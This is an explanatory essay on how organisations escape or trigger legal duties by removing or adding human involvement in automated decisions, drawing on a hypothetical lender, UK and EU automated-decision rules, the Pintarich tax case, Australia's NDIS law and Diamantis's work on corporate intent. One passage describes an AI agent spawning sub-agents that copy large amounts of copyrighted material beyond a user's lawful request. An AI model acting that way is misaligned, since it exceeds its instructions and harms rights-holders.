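# How automated systems escape legal duties that depend on human involvement in decisions

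## When does a legal duty depend on a human taking part?

A legal duty applies only when certain facts, called its trigger, are present. The duty to stop at a red light, for example, applies to whoever is driving. Many duties are triggered by something about a person, such as reviewing a file, intending a result, learning a fact or holding a licensed post. An organisation that automates the work can remove that trigger without changing the decision or its effect on the person who receives it. Other laws apply only where no person took part, so an organisation can try to avoid those duties by adding a person to the process.

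### One lender, three rules

An imaginary lender refuses 100,000 loan applications a year. Its scoring system marks low-scoring applications for refusal, and a human reviewer (a person who examines an automated output about a particular case) looks at each one before the letter goes out. The lender is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. The software company that developed the system and put it on the market is the provider. A legislature wants to protect the people this lender turns down and is considering three drafts of a law.

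- Rule A: anyone who reviews a refusal must have training, spend at least ten minutes on the case and record reasons.
- Rule B: a refusal made without meaningful human involvement requires notice to the applicant and a right to contest it.
- Rule C: every refusal, however made, needs recorded reasons and an appeal.

As long as the reviewers do their jobs, Rule A requires about 16,700 hours of work a year from the lender, Rule B requires nothing, and Rule C requires the lender to give reasons and handle appeals.

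Now suppose the lender removes the reviewers and automatically sends a refusal letter to anyone who scores below the line. Rule A's requirements for training, ten minutes of review and a record of reasons no longer apply, because nobody reviews the applications. The lender has broken no rule, and the same people are refused. This is escape by removal, which means avoiding a duty by removing the human whose involvement triggers it. Under Rule B, removing the reviewers increases the lender's duties, because all 100,000 applicants now have a right to be notified and to contest the decision. Rule C applies as it did before.

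Next the lender hires one clerk, who clicks "approve" on each refusal as it appears. At three seconds a click, the clerk clears a year's refusals in about 83 hours. Under Rule A, the lender breaks the rule 100,000 times if a click counts as a "review", and remains outside the rule if it does not. Under Rule B, the duty still applies because of the word "meaningful", since the clerk examines nothing. But the lender can now point to a human, and someone else must prove that the human did no real work. Without that word, the first click would have ended the duty. This tactic, escape by token review, avoids a duty that full automation triggers by adding a person who does not really review.

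| Rule | Trigger | Lender removes its reviewers | Lender then adds a person who only clicks "approve" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A person reviews a refusal | Duty lapses | Breach if a click counts as a review; no duty if it does not |
| B | No meaningful human involvement | Duty starts to apply | Duty still applies, but the lender can dispute it |
| C | A refusal | Duty applies | Duty applies |

Rule C is clearly the best rule for keeping a duty in force, but it does not keep a person in the process. Software can record the reasons, and it can also process the appeal unless the rule specifies who hears it.

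### Real rules of each kind

Until 2025, Britain's mortgage market had a rule similar to Rule A. According to *FCA proposes changes to mortgage rules*, by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, the old rule prohibited an "execution-only" sale, in which the customer buys without advice, if the firm and the customer had any spoken or other interactive dialogue during the sale. A customer who phoned with a question therefore generally had to get advice, while one who used only the website could buy without it. The duty was triggered by contact with a customer rather than by review of a refusal, as in Rule A, but the incentive was similar because a firm could avoid the duty by keeping its staff away from the customer.

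The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates these sales, removed this "interaction trigger" in July 2025. The FCA's *Mortgage Rule Review* (2025) records objections from mortgage intermediaries, several of whom feared that vulnerable customers would make complex decisions without advice. The FCA answered that customers would find it easier to ask questions, and that firms would have more chances to notice who needed help. It kept compulsory advice for some complex products, such as equity release. For other unadvised sales, with or without a conversation, firms must now consider what procedures they need to identify customers who may require advice or support to avoid foreseeable harm.

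Rule B has a much closer counterpart in UK law. Since 5 February 2026, section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has required safeguards for significant decisions about people where there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". UK law took this category, solely automated decisions, from Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The organisation must inform the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These safeguards would apply to the invented lender, because *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), from the UK data protection regulator (the ICO), gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant effect.

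The nearest match to Rule C is in American law. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB's) *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2026) explains that, under the Act and its implementing regulation, Regulation B, every creditor must tell applicants the outcome within 30 days of receiving a completed application. A refusal must be in writing and include either the specific principal reasons or notice of the right to request them. The match is partial because applicants have no right of appeal, but the refusal itself triggers the duty to give reasons. The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a circular on credit decisions made with algorithms, states that the duty covers all credit decisions "regardless of the technology used to make them". The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page shows that the Bureau withdrew the circular on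 12 May 2025, but the duty survived because it comes from the statute and the regulation.

Even Regulation B has a provision that depends on how the lender decides. A lender whose scoring system meets set statistical standards may use an applicant's age directly as a predictor, provided it does not count an elderly applicant's age against them. A lender that relies on a credit officer's judgment generally may not, so replacing the officer with a qualifying system loosens a restriction. Automation alone is not enough, because the CFPB also classes a scoring system that fails the statistical standards as "judgmental".

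### Necessary for the output, or only able to correct it

"Taking part" is vague. Engineers and lawyers often speak of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop", but they use these terms inconsistently. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) instead ask a causal question, which is what the process produces if the person does nothing.

Under one test, a person is in the loop if no run of the process can produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. Such a person is compared to a gate, though "required approver" is a plainer name.

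If the process produces a decision even when the person does nothing, the person is at most on the loop. A person is on the loop if (1) every default run, meaning every run in which nobody outside the process intervenes, produces a decision, and (2) in at least one possible run, the person steps in and prevents, changes or overrides the decision. Baum and Laux compare this person to a switch, and the role is that of a supervisor with override.

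Suppose the lender uses a veto window, in which refusals wait in a queue for 24 hours and then go out unless an employee stops them. On an ordinary day this looks just like a sign-off system, with the same employee viewing the same list on the same screen. But if the employee is off sick, all the letters go out, whereas a sign-off system would send none. Baum and Laux therefore class the veto window as a switch and mandatory sign-off as a gate, however routine the sign-off has become. They point out that an influential scale of automation levels from 2000 puts the two on neighbouring steps, as if one were just slightly more automated. An employee who stops a letter is necessary to that outcome, but not to the others.

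Under section 80 of the UK Act, whether a veto window counts as human involvement depends on who uses the system. For the intelligence services, a decision is entirely automated only if the process lacks an "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A veto window seems to supply that opportunity even if nobody opens the queue. The lender faces the stricter test of meaningful involvement. In its draft guidance, the ICO expects a trained person with authority to change the outcome to assess every decision before the organisation applies it, and does not accept occasional spot checks as sufficient. On that reading, a refusal that nobody examines during the veto window is solely automated.

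The causal test cannot show whether the person does any good. The clerk who must click "approve" before a letter goes out is a gate, but Baum and Laux deny that such a clerk provides oversight. They think a well-prepared supervisor who can override the system may protect people better.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) models an automated system as a computation that sometimes puts a query to a human. It calls a query "real" only if the human's answer can lead to more than one output, and halting the process does not count as an output. If none of the queries is real, the human is doing "trivial monitoring". This describes a clerk who can only pass a refusal letter or hold it back, because the letter needs the clerk's approval to go out but the clerk cannot change what it says. A legal test based on human presence counts the clerk as involved, while the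 word "meaningful" is meant to exclude people who have no influence over the content of a decision.

Chiodo and colleagues note that it is easy to show that a human is in the loop but hard to show how much the human actually has to do. A system could ask a person a question that needs real judgment and then ignore the answer, and an outsider could still mistake this for human review. The same is true when a reviewer looks only at the credit score, a step a machine could do just as well.

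### Avoidance, breach and gaps

Cases in which automation leaves people with less protection include conduct the law permits, conduct it forbids and situations it never addressed. Calling them all loopholes ignores these differences.

Lawful avoidance means arranging a decision process so that the duty's trigger is absent. The lender that dismisses its reviewers under Rule A does this. So does an organisation that escapes Rule B by paying for real review, which is presumably what the drafters wanted. *Meaningful human involvement*, part of the ICO's findings on automated recruitment, states that employers may either involve a person meaningfully in each decision about each candidate or automate and apply the safeguards.

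A deployer is in breach when the trigger is present and the deployer does not do what the duty requires. The ICO describes a hiring tool that marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review all the scores but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classes those rejections as solely automated. An employer is therefore in breach if it has no safeguards because it believes its managers are deciding.

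Most of the employers believed they were using the tools to support human decisions, but the evidence the regulator saw pointed the other way. A token review can therefore come about without anyone planning one, so it is risky to infer a motive from the arrangement alone. Token review also tends to fail the people who most need a real one. Strong candidates get a careful look while weak ones get only a click, and in the lender's case every applicant the rules protect is in the weak group. On deliberate pretence, *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), warns that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement".

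In Britain, the line between avoiding these duties and breaching them is still unsettled. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers systems that send uncertain predictions to a person to judge unaided and let confident ones through with little more than formal human approval. It argues that having a human formally involved may be enough to avoid the UK safeguards, even where the decision is automated in substance. Draft guidance from the regulator, the ICO, points firmly against this, but it appears not to have been finalised, since the ICO's *AdTech 3.0*, published in November 2026, lists the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. Ministers can also decide by regulation which cases count as meaningful involvement.

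A gap in the law, by contrast, is unintended. India's motor law presumes a driver in effective control. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) reports that legal commentators read this as effectively barring fully driverless cars, and that no separate framework assigns liability to software when there is no human driver. The statute predates the standard terms for driving automation, and its drafters knew only cars with human drivers.

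### Four facts about people

Duties that depend on human involvement commonly rest on one of four facts.

- Deciding: a right to reasons or to an appeal may exist only once somebody has made a decision, which leaves room to argue that a computer's output is not one.
- Intending: in April 2026 the CFPB removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, so a claim of credit discrimination under that regulation now needs an intent to discriminate and not just a discriminatory result.
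- Knowing: the same regulation bars statements that a creditor "knows or should know" would lead a reasonable person to expect worse treatment because of, for example, their race or sex.
- Filling a role: in India, according to *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India*, AI can draft a company's figures but only a human chartered accountant can certify its financial statements.

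## Can a computer's output fail to count as a government decision?

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia held that a tax office letter waiving most of a man's interest bill was not a decision to waive it, because no official had reached that conclusion. The ruling matters for automated systems because a right to reasons or an appeal may exist only once there is a decision.

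### The letter the officer did not read

Joseph Pintarich filed his tax returns for 2010 to 2013 late. In November 2014 the tax office sent him a statement showing that he owed A$1,156,787.72, including about A$821,000 in tax and about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest, and the request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart.

The two men spoke by phone in early December and understood their agreement differently. Celantano noted that Pintarich would pay the tax in full while the office considered the interest. Pintarich remembered Celantano saying that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with". He asked for that in writing so he could take it to his bank.

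Celantano keyed some information into one of the office's hundreds of templates for bulk letters. The system generated the letter and sent it from another place, and Celantano did not read it first. In the letter, dated 8 December 2014, the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" that included estimated interest up to that date. This was A$317,672 less than the debt on the statement. Celantano later told the court that he could not explain how the sentence about interest came to be in the letter.

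The bank lent Pintarich the money relying on the letter, and he paid on the due date. The tax office then told his accountant that it was still considering whether to waive the interest. In May 2015 it refused to waive most of it and demanded A$344,604.90 within 14 days. After further requests, it waived part of the interest in May 2016, partly because the letter had led him to borrow.

Pintarich asked the court to set aside the 2016 decision. He argued that the letter had already waived the interest, so the office had nothing left to decide in 2016. Both sides accepted that if the office had made a decision in 2014, it had no power to make another. The case therefore depended on whether the letter was, or at least reflected, a decision.

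### What the judges thought a decision was

The majority, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, agreed with Pintarich that the letter, read naturally, meant the office would take the lump sum in full settlement. But they ruled against him, holding that a decision to waive interest needs "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward expression of that conclusion, and that only the outward expression existed here.

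The trial judge had found that Celantano never considered whether to waive the interest, and Pintarich did not challenge that finding. Celantano thought he lacked the authority because an internal policy limited officers at his level to waiving at most A$75,000, but his legal authority had no limit. He had reached a conclusion about giving Pintarich time to pay, but the majority treated that as a separate matter.

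The majority, Moshinsky and Derrington, took their test from a case about a refugee tribunal. A tribunal member had signed a decision and handed it to the registry, and the applicant's adviser sent in more material later that day. The court had to decide whether the decision was already final. Nobody doubted that the member had reached a conclusion, so the court did not have to consider what happens when the mental element is missing. Moshinsky and Derrington saw no reason why the same two elements should not apply to tax interest, though they accepted that the test might not suit every issue.

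Justice Kerr read the letter in the same way but would have allowed the appeal. His argument has five steps.

1. The two-part test describes what officials usually do when they make a valid decision. It was never meant to settle the minimum that something needs to count as a decision at all.
2. People can make a decision without thinking about it, and can make one they did not intend. Kerr cited a council that had two applications to hold a polo tournament on the same beach on the same day. By granting one it refused the other, whether or not anyone thought about refusing.
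3. Government computers already make complex decisions with no human mental process, so the legal idea of a decision has to keep up.
4. A court should therefore ask whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision.
5. Celantano's letter passes that test. He had the authority, the request was his to handle, and he meant to send a letter. Kerr thought he was like an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake in it and signs it without checking.

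Under Kerr's approach, some documents still do not count as decisions. His example is a tax demand from a dog catcher, which anyone could safely ignore.

The majority answered the second step by saying that the polo case concerned rights of review, a different issue. They also thought that a letter like Pintarich's was "unlikely to arise very often", and that an agency would usually need evidence before it could disown one. Kerr doubted that such letters would stay rare as officials came to depend more on automated systems. The need for evidence is not very reassuring either, because evidence of what an official was thinking comes mostly from the official.

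Kerr also noted that the tax office could have argued that the letter was a decision but an invalid one, though it chose not to. An agency can sometimes lawfully make an invalid decision again, so a court could adopt Kerr's view without holding agencies to every misprint.

In October 2018, the High Court refused to hear a further appeal by Pintarich because it thought the appeal had insufficient prospects of success (Huggins, 2018, *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*).

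### Reliance, review and the limits of the case

The most direct consequence is that relying on a favourable letter becomes risky. The recipient cannot tell whether an official reached the conclusion in it, and if nobody did, the agency may be able to go back on it. Pintarich got the offer in writing and showed it to his bank, as a careful person would. Kerr pointed out that the bank may have lent money because of the letter.

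Contract or estoppel might offer another way to hold an agency to its word. Estoppel can stop someone from going back on a statement that another person has relied on. The judges raised both arguments at the appeal hearing, and Pintarich then asked to add them to his case. The Federal Court of Australia refused because the tax office might have called different evidence if he had raised them at the trial. The court therefore left open whether either argument would have worked.

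The effect of the majority's test on review rights is less certain. If a program rejects a claim for a benefit, and the law lets people appeal against "a decision", an agency could use the test to argue that there was no decision to appeal against. The court did not hold this, and it treated cases about review rights as raising a separate question.

The argument could also hurt an agency that makes it. If nobody has decided a claim, the claim is presumably still pending, and if a program stopped a benefit without a decision, the benefit may never have lawfully ended. The agency would therefore have trouble arguing that it made no decision if it also wants its refusals to have legal effect.

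The facts also limit the case's reach. Celantano was involved from start to finish, and no letter would have gone out without him. That made him a gate in Baum and Laux's terms, but it did not make the letter a decision about interest. By contrast, the clerk who clicks "approve" on every loan refusal knows what each click does and so has probably reached a conclusion, however little thought went into it. Under the majority's test, a letter whose contents nobody knew about would not count as a decision, but a token review might well count as one.

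The case is evidence of a gap in the law, but the tax office had not automated anything in order to avoid review. It used a template, sent out the wrong text and then considered the interest request more than once.

### Attribution rules

Legislatures can close this gap with an attribution rule, which treats a machine's output as the act of a named person or body. Kerr's example was section 66 of the *Business Names Registration Act 2011*, which allows computer programs to make decisions that count as those of a government agency.

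If a program rejects an application to register a business name, section 66 makes that rejection the agency's decision, so any rights a person has against the agency's decisions apply to it. A court doesn't have to look for an official who thought about the application. Such rules were common even before the Pintarich appeal. Huggins cites a 2017 count of 29 provisions, covering 11 federal agencies, that let computers make decisions on behalf of the responsible officer.

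Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC) drafts the country's federal bills. According to OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (last updated 5 March 2026), a system that makes administrative decisions under legislation needs express legislative authority. The legislation must also identify a natural person, by position or title, as having ultimate responsibility. Drafters typically do this by providing that the system's decision is "taken to be made by" that person, usually a minister or agency head.

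The note is a starting point for agencies, not official policy. It is slightly inconsistent, because its list of usual nominees includes "the entity itself" where an agency has its own legal personality, and an agency is not a natural person. An applicant can seek review either way, but naming an individual makes it harder for everyone in a department to assume that someone else is responsible.

### Automating discretion in disability insurance

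Business names are a fairly easy case because much of the work is checking applications against rules. A 2026 law applies the same technique to judgement and discretion in Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with permanent and significant disability. The Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) describes new provisions that let the chief executive of the agency running the scheme arrange, in writing, for computer programs to act under listed parts of the scheme's Act. The minister can add to the list, but parliament can veto additions. The law treats whatever the program does under the arrangement as the chief executive's own action.

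The program may make an "evaluative determination", which means exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. Including states of mind directly addresses the problem in Pintarich's case, where the tax law let the office waive interest only if it was "satisfied" of certain things, and Celantano had never been satisfied of them.

In practice, the NDIS law replaces the decision-maker's state of mind with a list of circumstances. Before a program can make an evaluative determination, the chief executive must issue a "standard operating procedure instrument", which works like a decision tree. The answer is always yes if circumstance A, B, C or D is present, always no if E, F, G or H is present, and left to a human otherwise. Each circumstance has to be objective enough for a program to identify, and the chief executive must be satisfied that the list reflects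 how they would decide.

In the memorandum's example, the program approves a claim for low-cost assistive technology if the item costs less than a set amount, appears on a pre-approved list and fits the person's existing plan.

The chief executive therefore exercises human judgment once, when settling the list, and not each time a claim arrives. That seems sensible for routine equipment, but it is harder to defend where the law gives an official discretion to deal with cases nobody expected. Cases outside the list go to a human, which helps, but the program will still reject a claim that matches circumstance E and is also unusual in some way the list does not mention. OPC warns of this general problem, noting that Senate committees check whether an automated system could limit a discretion by applying fixed criteria inflexibly.

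The law contains several safeguards. The chief executive cannot delegate the power to set up these arrangements, and must take all reasonable steps to ensure that a program does only what a human could validly have done. Where the law already requires the agency to notify someone of an action, the notice must mention that a computer program took it. The chief executive can also replace the program's decision if it was not "correct or preferable".

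Supporters and critics disagree about how the attribution rule affects review. According to the Parliament of Australia memorandum, people keep the review rights they would have had if a human had decided, but gain none where none existed before. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, argued before the bill passed that it would make automated decisions harder to review, as reported in iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Santow co-directs the Human Technology Institute (2026), which complained of "hidden limitations" on review in its submission to the Senate inquiry. The rule does seem to answer the narrow objection that a computer's output is not a decision, but it leaves open whether people can challenge that decision effectively.

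Attributing a computer's decision to an official does less to protect people who rely on it. Pintarich's case rested on the argument that the tax office could not decide the same thing twice. The NDIS chief executive, however, has the power to substitute a new decision for the program's, which helps someone the program wrongly refused but hurts someone who has already acted on an approval.

The rule might not have helped with Pintarich's letter either. It covers only action under a written arrangement, and the memorandum explains that an agency generally needs no special authority for a program that only helps an official decide or sends out notices. Celantano's template was much more like that kind of program. If a similar system put a stray sentence in an NDIS letter, a court might have to go back to the two-part test.

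Some outcomes also involve no decision for the law to attribute. Under one of the new provisions, funding in older plans rises automatically once the minister sets an indexation factor. The memorandum calls provisions like this "self-executing" because the chief executive makes no decision. Nobody is likely to complain about an automatic increase, but a legislature could write an automatic cut in much the same way.

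The law can also count inaction as a decision. If the agency does not answer a request to reassess someone's plan within 90 days, the law now treats the request as refused, and the person can seek review. *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's summary of the Senate amendments of 18 August, includes this rule and lists no changes to the automation provisions.

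Parliament passed the bill on 19 August 2026, and it became law the next day when the Governor-General signed it, according to the scheme's website, NDIS (2026). The automation provisions were due to start seven days later, on 27 August.

### Nobody has considered the case

An attribution rule identifies a decision-maker but does not require that person to look at the computer's outputs. The NDIS chief executive is legally responsible for every output under the arrangement and may never see most of them. A person who gets a bad result can seek review where the Act allows it, but until they do, it is possible that no human has considered their case.

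Even a face-to-face assessment may not give a human control over the outcome. Since November 2025, Australia has used a compulsory tool to set funding levels for aged care. Human assessors collect the information, and the tool classifies the person. iTnews reports that in many cases, people whose health had worsened asked for a reassessment and were given a lower level of support, and that the assessors who had met them could not override the result. By the time of a Senate inquiry, the department had received 834 requests for internal review.

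The Senate passed a bill to make the tool support assessors' judgement instead of replacing it. Kate Chaney, an independent member of the House of Representatives, wants a rule for the whole federal government, and introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill on 7 September 2026. According to her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), it would require agencies to be open about where they use automated decisions. It would also require human oversight and the power to override for high-risk decisions, along with a fast right to review.

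Chaney argues that the fix for aged care came late and covers only results that are "clearly incorrect". Her bill responds to a recommendation of the royal commission into Robodebt, the government's unlawful automated debt-recovery scheme. It would go further than attribution by requiring a person to oversee high-risk decisions, although how much that person would examine is a separate problem. It is a private member's bill, and these rarely pass without government support. The government has asked the Attorney-General to develop its own framework.

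### A duty to disclose that starts on 10 December 2026

People can only challenge an automated decision if they know about it. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner checked what 23 federal agencies with legal authority to automate decisions had published under freedom-of-information rules. Only four (17%) disclosed that they automated decisions.

A new privacy duty begins on 10 December 2026. It covers federal agencies, organisations with an annual turnover above A$3 million and some others. According to OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026), the duty applies when three things are true:

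- the organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making one;
- the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests;
- the program uses personal information about that person.

The organisation must then state in its privacy policy what kinds of personal information its programs use, what kinds of decisions they make on their own, and what kinds they substantially help to make.

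This trigger is fairly hard to escape because it depends on what the program does, so removing the human reviewers does not end the duty. If the lender that refuses 100,000 loans a year were in Australia and added a clerk to click "approve" on the refusals, they would move from the list of solely automated decisions to the list of assisted ones. The wording also implies that a computer program can make a decision, which makes it hard to argue otherwise from Pintarich's case. The main uncertainty is how much a program must contribute before its work is "substantially and directly related" to a decision, and the OAIC asked for views on this in May 2026.

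But the duty doesn't require the organisation to tell an applicant that a program handled their case, and it gives the applicant no right to contest the result or ask for more information. Western Australia's law, which took effect on 1 July 2026, is stricter. The bodies it covers must notify people of significant automated decisions, explain on request how they use automation, and let people ask for a human to intervene.

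## What happens to rules about intent and knowledge when no employee looks?

A company has no mind, so a court must decide whose thoughts count when a rule depends on what the company intended or knew. American courts mostly count employees' thoughts. When software takes over an employee's work, there may be no thoughts to count, much as the judges in Pintarich's case found that no official had reached a conclusion. Rules about knowledge can also make it safer for a company to keep its staff from looking.

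### How a company comes to have an intention

The main doctrine is respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer". It treats an employee's acts and thoughts as the employer's if the employee was working within the scope of the job and meant, at least in part, to benefit the employer. *Algorithms Acting Badly* (Diamantis, 2021) shows that courts apply both conditions loosely. An employee who disobeys orders can still be acting within the scope of the job, and the employer need not actually benefit.

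Some courts also add employees' knowledge together. In 1987 a federal appeals court reviewed the Bank of New England's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals. It held that if one employee knows one part of a reporting requirement, a second knows another part and a third the rest, "the bank knows them all". Few courts elsewhere have adopted this approach, and it still requires employees who each know something.

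In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), University of Iowa law professor Mihailis Diamantis discusses what this means for automation.

1. Many of the most important corporate liability laws require a mental state such as purpose or knowledge.
2. Courts find a company's mental state by finding an employee's.
3. An algorithm is not an employee and has no mental state.
4. So if an algorithm makes the decision, and no employee has the required mental state, the company doesn't have it either. This is true even if the company behaves exactly as it would if its staff were acting on purpose.

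In a summary for Oxford Law Blogs, Diamantis argues that safe algorithms take years to build and test, but a company that is liable for its employees' misconduct and not for its software's has a reason to switch to software before that work is done.

### A biased refusal with no biased employee

Suppose a credit officer at the imaginary lender, which refuses 100,000 loan applications a year, used to refuse 500 applicants a year because they were Black. One of those applicants sues under a rule that forbids refusing credit for a racially discriminatory purpose. The applicant has to prove the officer's purpose, perhaps from emails or from approvals of white applicants with the same finances. If the applicant succeeds, the officer's purpose counts as the lender's because the officer was doing the lender's work, and the applicant wins.

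The lender then replaces the officer with a model trained on ten years of past decisions. Race is not an input, but the model uses postcodes and shopping habits, which help predict which applications the lender used to approve, and it refuses nearly the same 500 people. The programmers wanted accurate predictions and the manager wanted cheaper decisions. Nobody at the lender refused these applicants because of their race, so there is no such purpose to attribute to the company, and the claim probably fails.

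The applicant could argue that the lender continued the officer's discrimination by copying it. That argument would be decent if someone at the lender knew what was in the old files, but weak otherwise.

Showing that managers found out may not be enough to prove discriminatory purpose. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the US Supreme Court held that such a purpose means acting "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. A manager who learns about the 500 refusals and keeps the model because it makes money seems to be acting in spite of the harm. A court could still infer a discriminatory purpose, especially if the manager turned down a model that was equally accurate and less harmful.

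Diamantis chose an example that suits the argument, because the officer's purpose could be proved. Rules that require proof of purpose also miss much discrimination by humans, such as that of an officer who is biased without realising it. Automation makes no difference to those victims, because they already had no claim under this rule.

### What the company can still be liable for

Diamantis accepts that rules about negligence and recklessness still apply in some cases. If the lender's staff released the model without checking it for obvious problems, their carelessness counts as the lender's. But this only helps when carelessness is enough to break the law, and it isn't enough under a rule that requires discriminatory purpose. Diamantis also argues that a system that learns on its own can cause harm even when everyone involved was careful.

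Strict product liability requires no fault, but it fits these cases badly. Diamantis points out that software a bank builds for its own use may not be a "product", and that the doctrine deals mainly with physical harm, so a refused loan falls outside it. Diamantis also says that bystanders generally cannot sue, which seems too pessimistic. California's Supreme Court let bystanders recover for defective products as early as 1969, and many other states have followed, though this does not help a loan applicant whose harm isn't physical.

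Disparate-impact rules would help the applicant most. Under these rules, a practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification, whatever anyone intended, so the rules can still apply when a model replaces the officer. But legislatures and regulators can repeal them. Regulation B no longer includes an effects test, so the gap Diamantis described is wider for ordinary loans than it was in 2020. Other laws still cover some loans. In 2015 the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over allegations that its automated underwriting put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage.

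The intentions of the people who chose or built the system also still count. Diamantis describes a price-fixing case about posters sold on Amazon Marketplace. One seller programmed its software to price just below the cheapest competitor outside the conspiracy, and another programmed its software to match that price. The software then ran the scheme with little human involvement, while the conspirators spot-checked the prices. Prosecutors had no trouble charging executives, because the executives had agreed on the scheme before the software ran.

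Singapore's Court of Appeal also looked to the builder in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). A glitch on a cryptocurrency exchange led trading programs to make deals at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange cancelled them. It argued that the deals rested on a mistake that the other side knew about. Programs have no knowledge of their own, so the court examined what the programmer had known and intended, from writing the program up to the time of the deals. It found no knowledge of a mistake and ruled against the exchange. The judges stressed that the program was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input. Relying on the programmer's knowledge is reasonable for such a program, but less so for a model that has learned a pattern its programmers never noticed.

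So Diamantis is right about a fairly specific kind of case, where the rule requires purpose or knowledge, the system found the harmful pattern by itself, and no manager knew enough, or wanted the result enough, to satisfy the rule. The biased loan model is such a case, but much corporate misconduct with software is not.

### Treating an algorithm as an employee

Diamantis's remedy changed over several papers. *The Extended Corporate Mind* suggests that courts should sometimes treat a company as "knowing" the information on its servers and "intending" what its automated systems decide. A company that uses an algorithm in an employee's role would then have the same mental state as a company whose employees behaved the same way.

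*Algorithms Acting Badly* then addresses when an algorithm's conduct counts as the company's. Companies are responsible for their employees' conduct because they control them and benefit from their work, and Diamantis argues that both reasons apply to software. Either reason alone would cover too many parties, such as a cloud host that can switch off a model in which it has no stake, or an investor who profits from a model but cannot change it. Diamantis therefore requires both control and benefit, which Oxford Law Blogs (2020) presents as the "beneficial-control account".

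The fullest version is in Diamantis (2022), *Employed Algorithms*, which also asserts that some companies already automate to limit their liability. *Employed Algorithms* defines an algorithm as "employed" by a company if the company has substantial control over it and gets substantial benefits from it. If an employed algorithm causes harm, the company would be liable as if the algorithm were a human employee. The lender's model would qualify easily, because the lender picks the cut-off score, can retrain or withdraw the model, and keeps the profits.

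But calling the model an employee does not give it a purpose. The rule in the example punishes refusals made because of race, so a court would have to ask what a human in the model's place would have been thinking. A human who refused the same 500 people might have been racist or might have followed a scoring sheet in good faith. If the court assumes racism, the lender is liable for the pattern of refusals whatever caused it, which comes close to the disparate-impact rule that the regulator has just removed. If the court assumes good faith, the applicant loses again. Diamantis's earlier idea of inferring mental states from patterns of conduct is meant to settle which assumption is right, but the same pattern can fit both.

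The control test also gives companies a new reason to avoid control over the models they use. A lender could rent a model from a provider that keeps control of the settings, then argue that it lacks substantial control itself. Businesses already do something similar when they hire independent contractors instead of employees. A court could reply that choosing the model and acting on its scores is enough control, but the test would then exclude very few deployers.

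Many critics already consider respondeat superior unfair because it punishes companies for staff they could not have stopped. Extending it to software would sometimes punish a company for an outcome that nobody could have predicted. Diamantis answers that the company is best placed to test and correct the system, and that employees are unpredictable too. I think this answer justifies damages but is weaker for criminal convictions, since Diamantis rejects strict product liability as a model for criminal law on the ground that it ignores blame.

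Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose an evidence rule instead. Their example is a user who asks an AI agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates further agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user's instruction was lawful and very general, so it is hard to show that the user intended or knew about the copying. Under the proposed rule, courts would treat the system's goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety design as a proxy for the standard of care. They would then use this evidence to trace blame back to developers, deployers and users. This keeps the focus on human choices, which is an advantage over treating software as staff. But the rule helps less with the loan model, because that model's goal was only to predict approvals.

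Diamantis has also become more cautious about the available options. *Vicarious Liability for AI* (Diamantis 2023) lists criteria that any rule that holds companies liable for their algorithms should meet, and finds that most existing liability models fail them.

### When it is safer not to know

A lender that never tests its model for racial disparities has no test results for a claimant to find. Rules about knowledge make this problem worse, because a company can often choose what its staff see.

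Actual knowledge means the company was aware of something, which in practice usually means an employee was. Constructive knowledge means a reasonable company in its position would have known, whether or not this one did. US employers, for example, can be liable for harassment between colleagues that they "should have known" about, so a manager cannot protect the firm by avoiding the shop floor. Two other standards fall between these.

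| Standard | What must be proved | If the company's staff never look |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | The company was aware of the particular fact | Usually no liability, unless a court counts a software alert as awareness |
| "Red flag" knowledge, in copyright law | The company was aware of facts that made the infringement obvious | Usually no liability, because nobody saw those facts |
| Wilful blindness | The company thought the fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it | Liability if there is proof of both the suspicion and the avoidance |
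| Constructive knowledge | A reasonable company would have known | Liability if a reasonable company would have looked |

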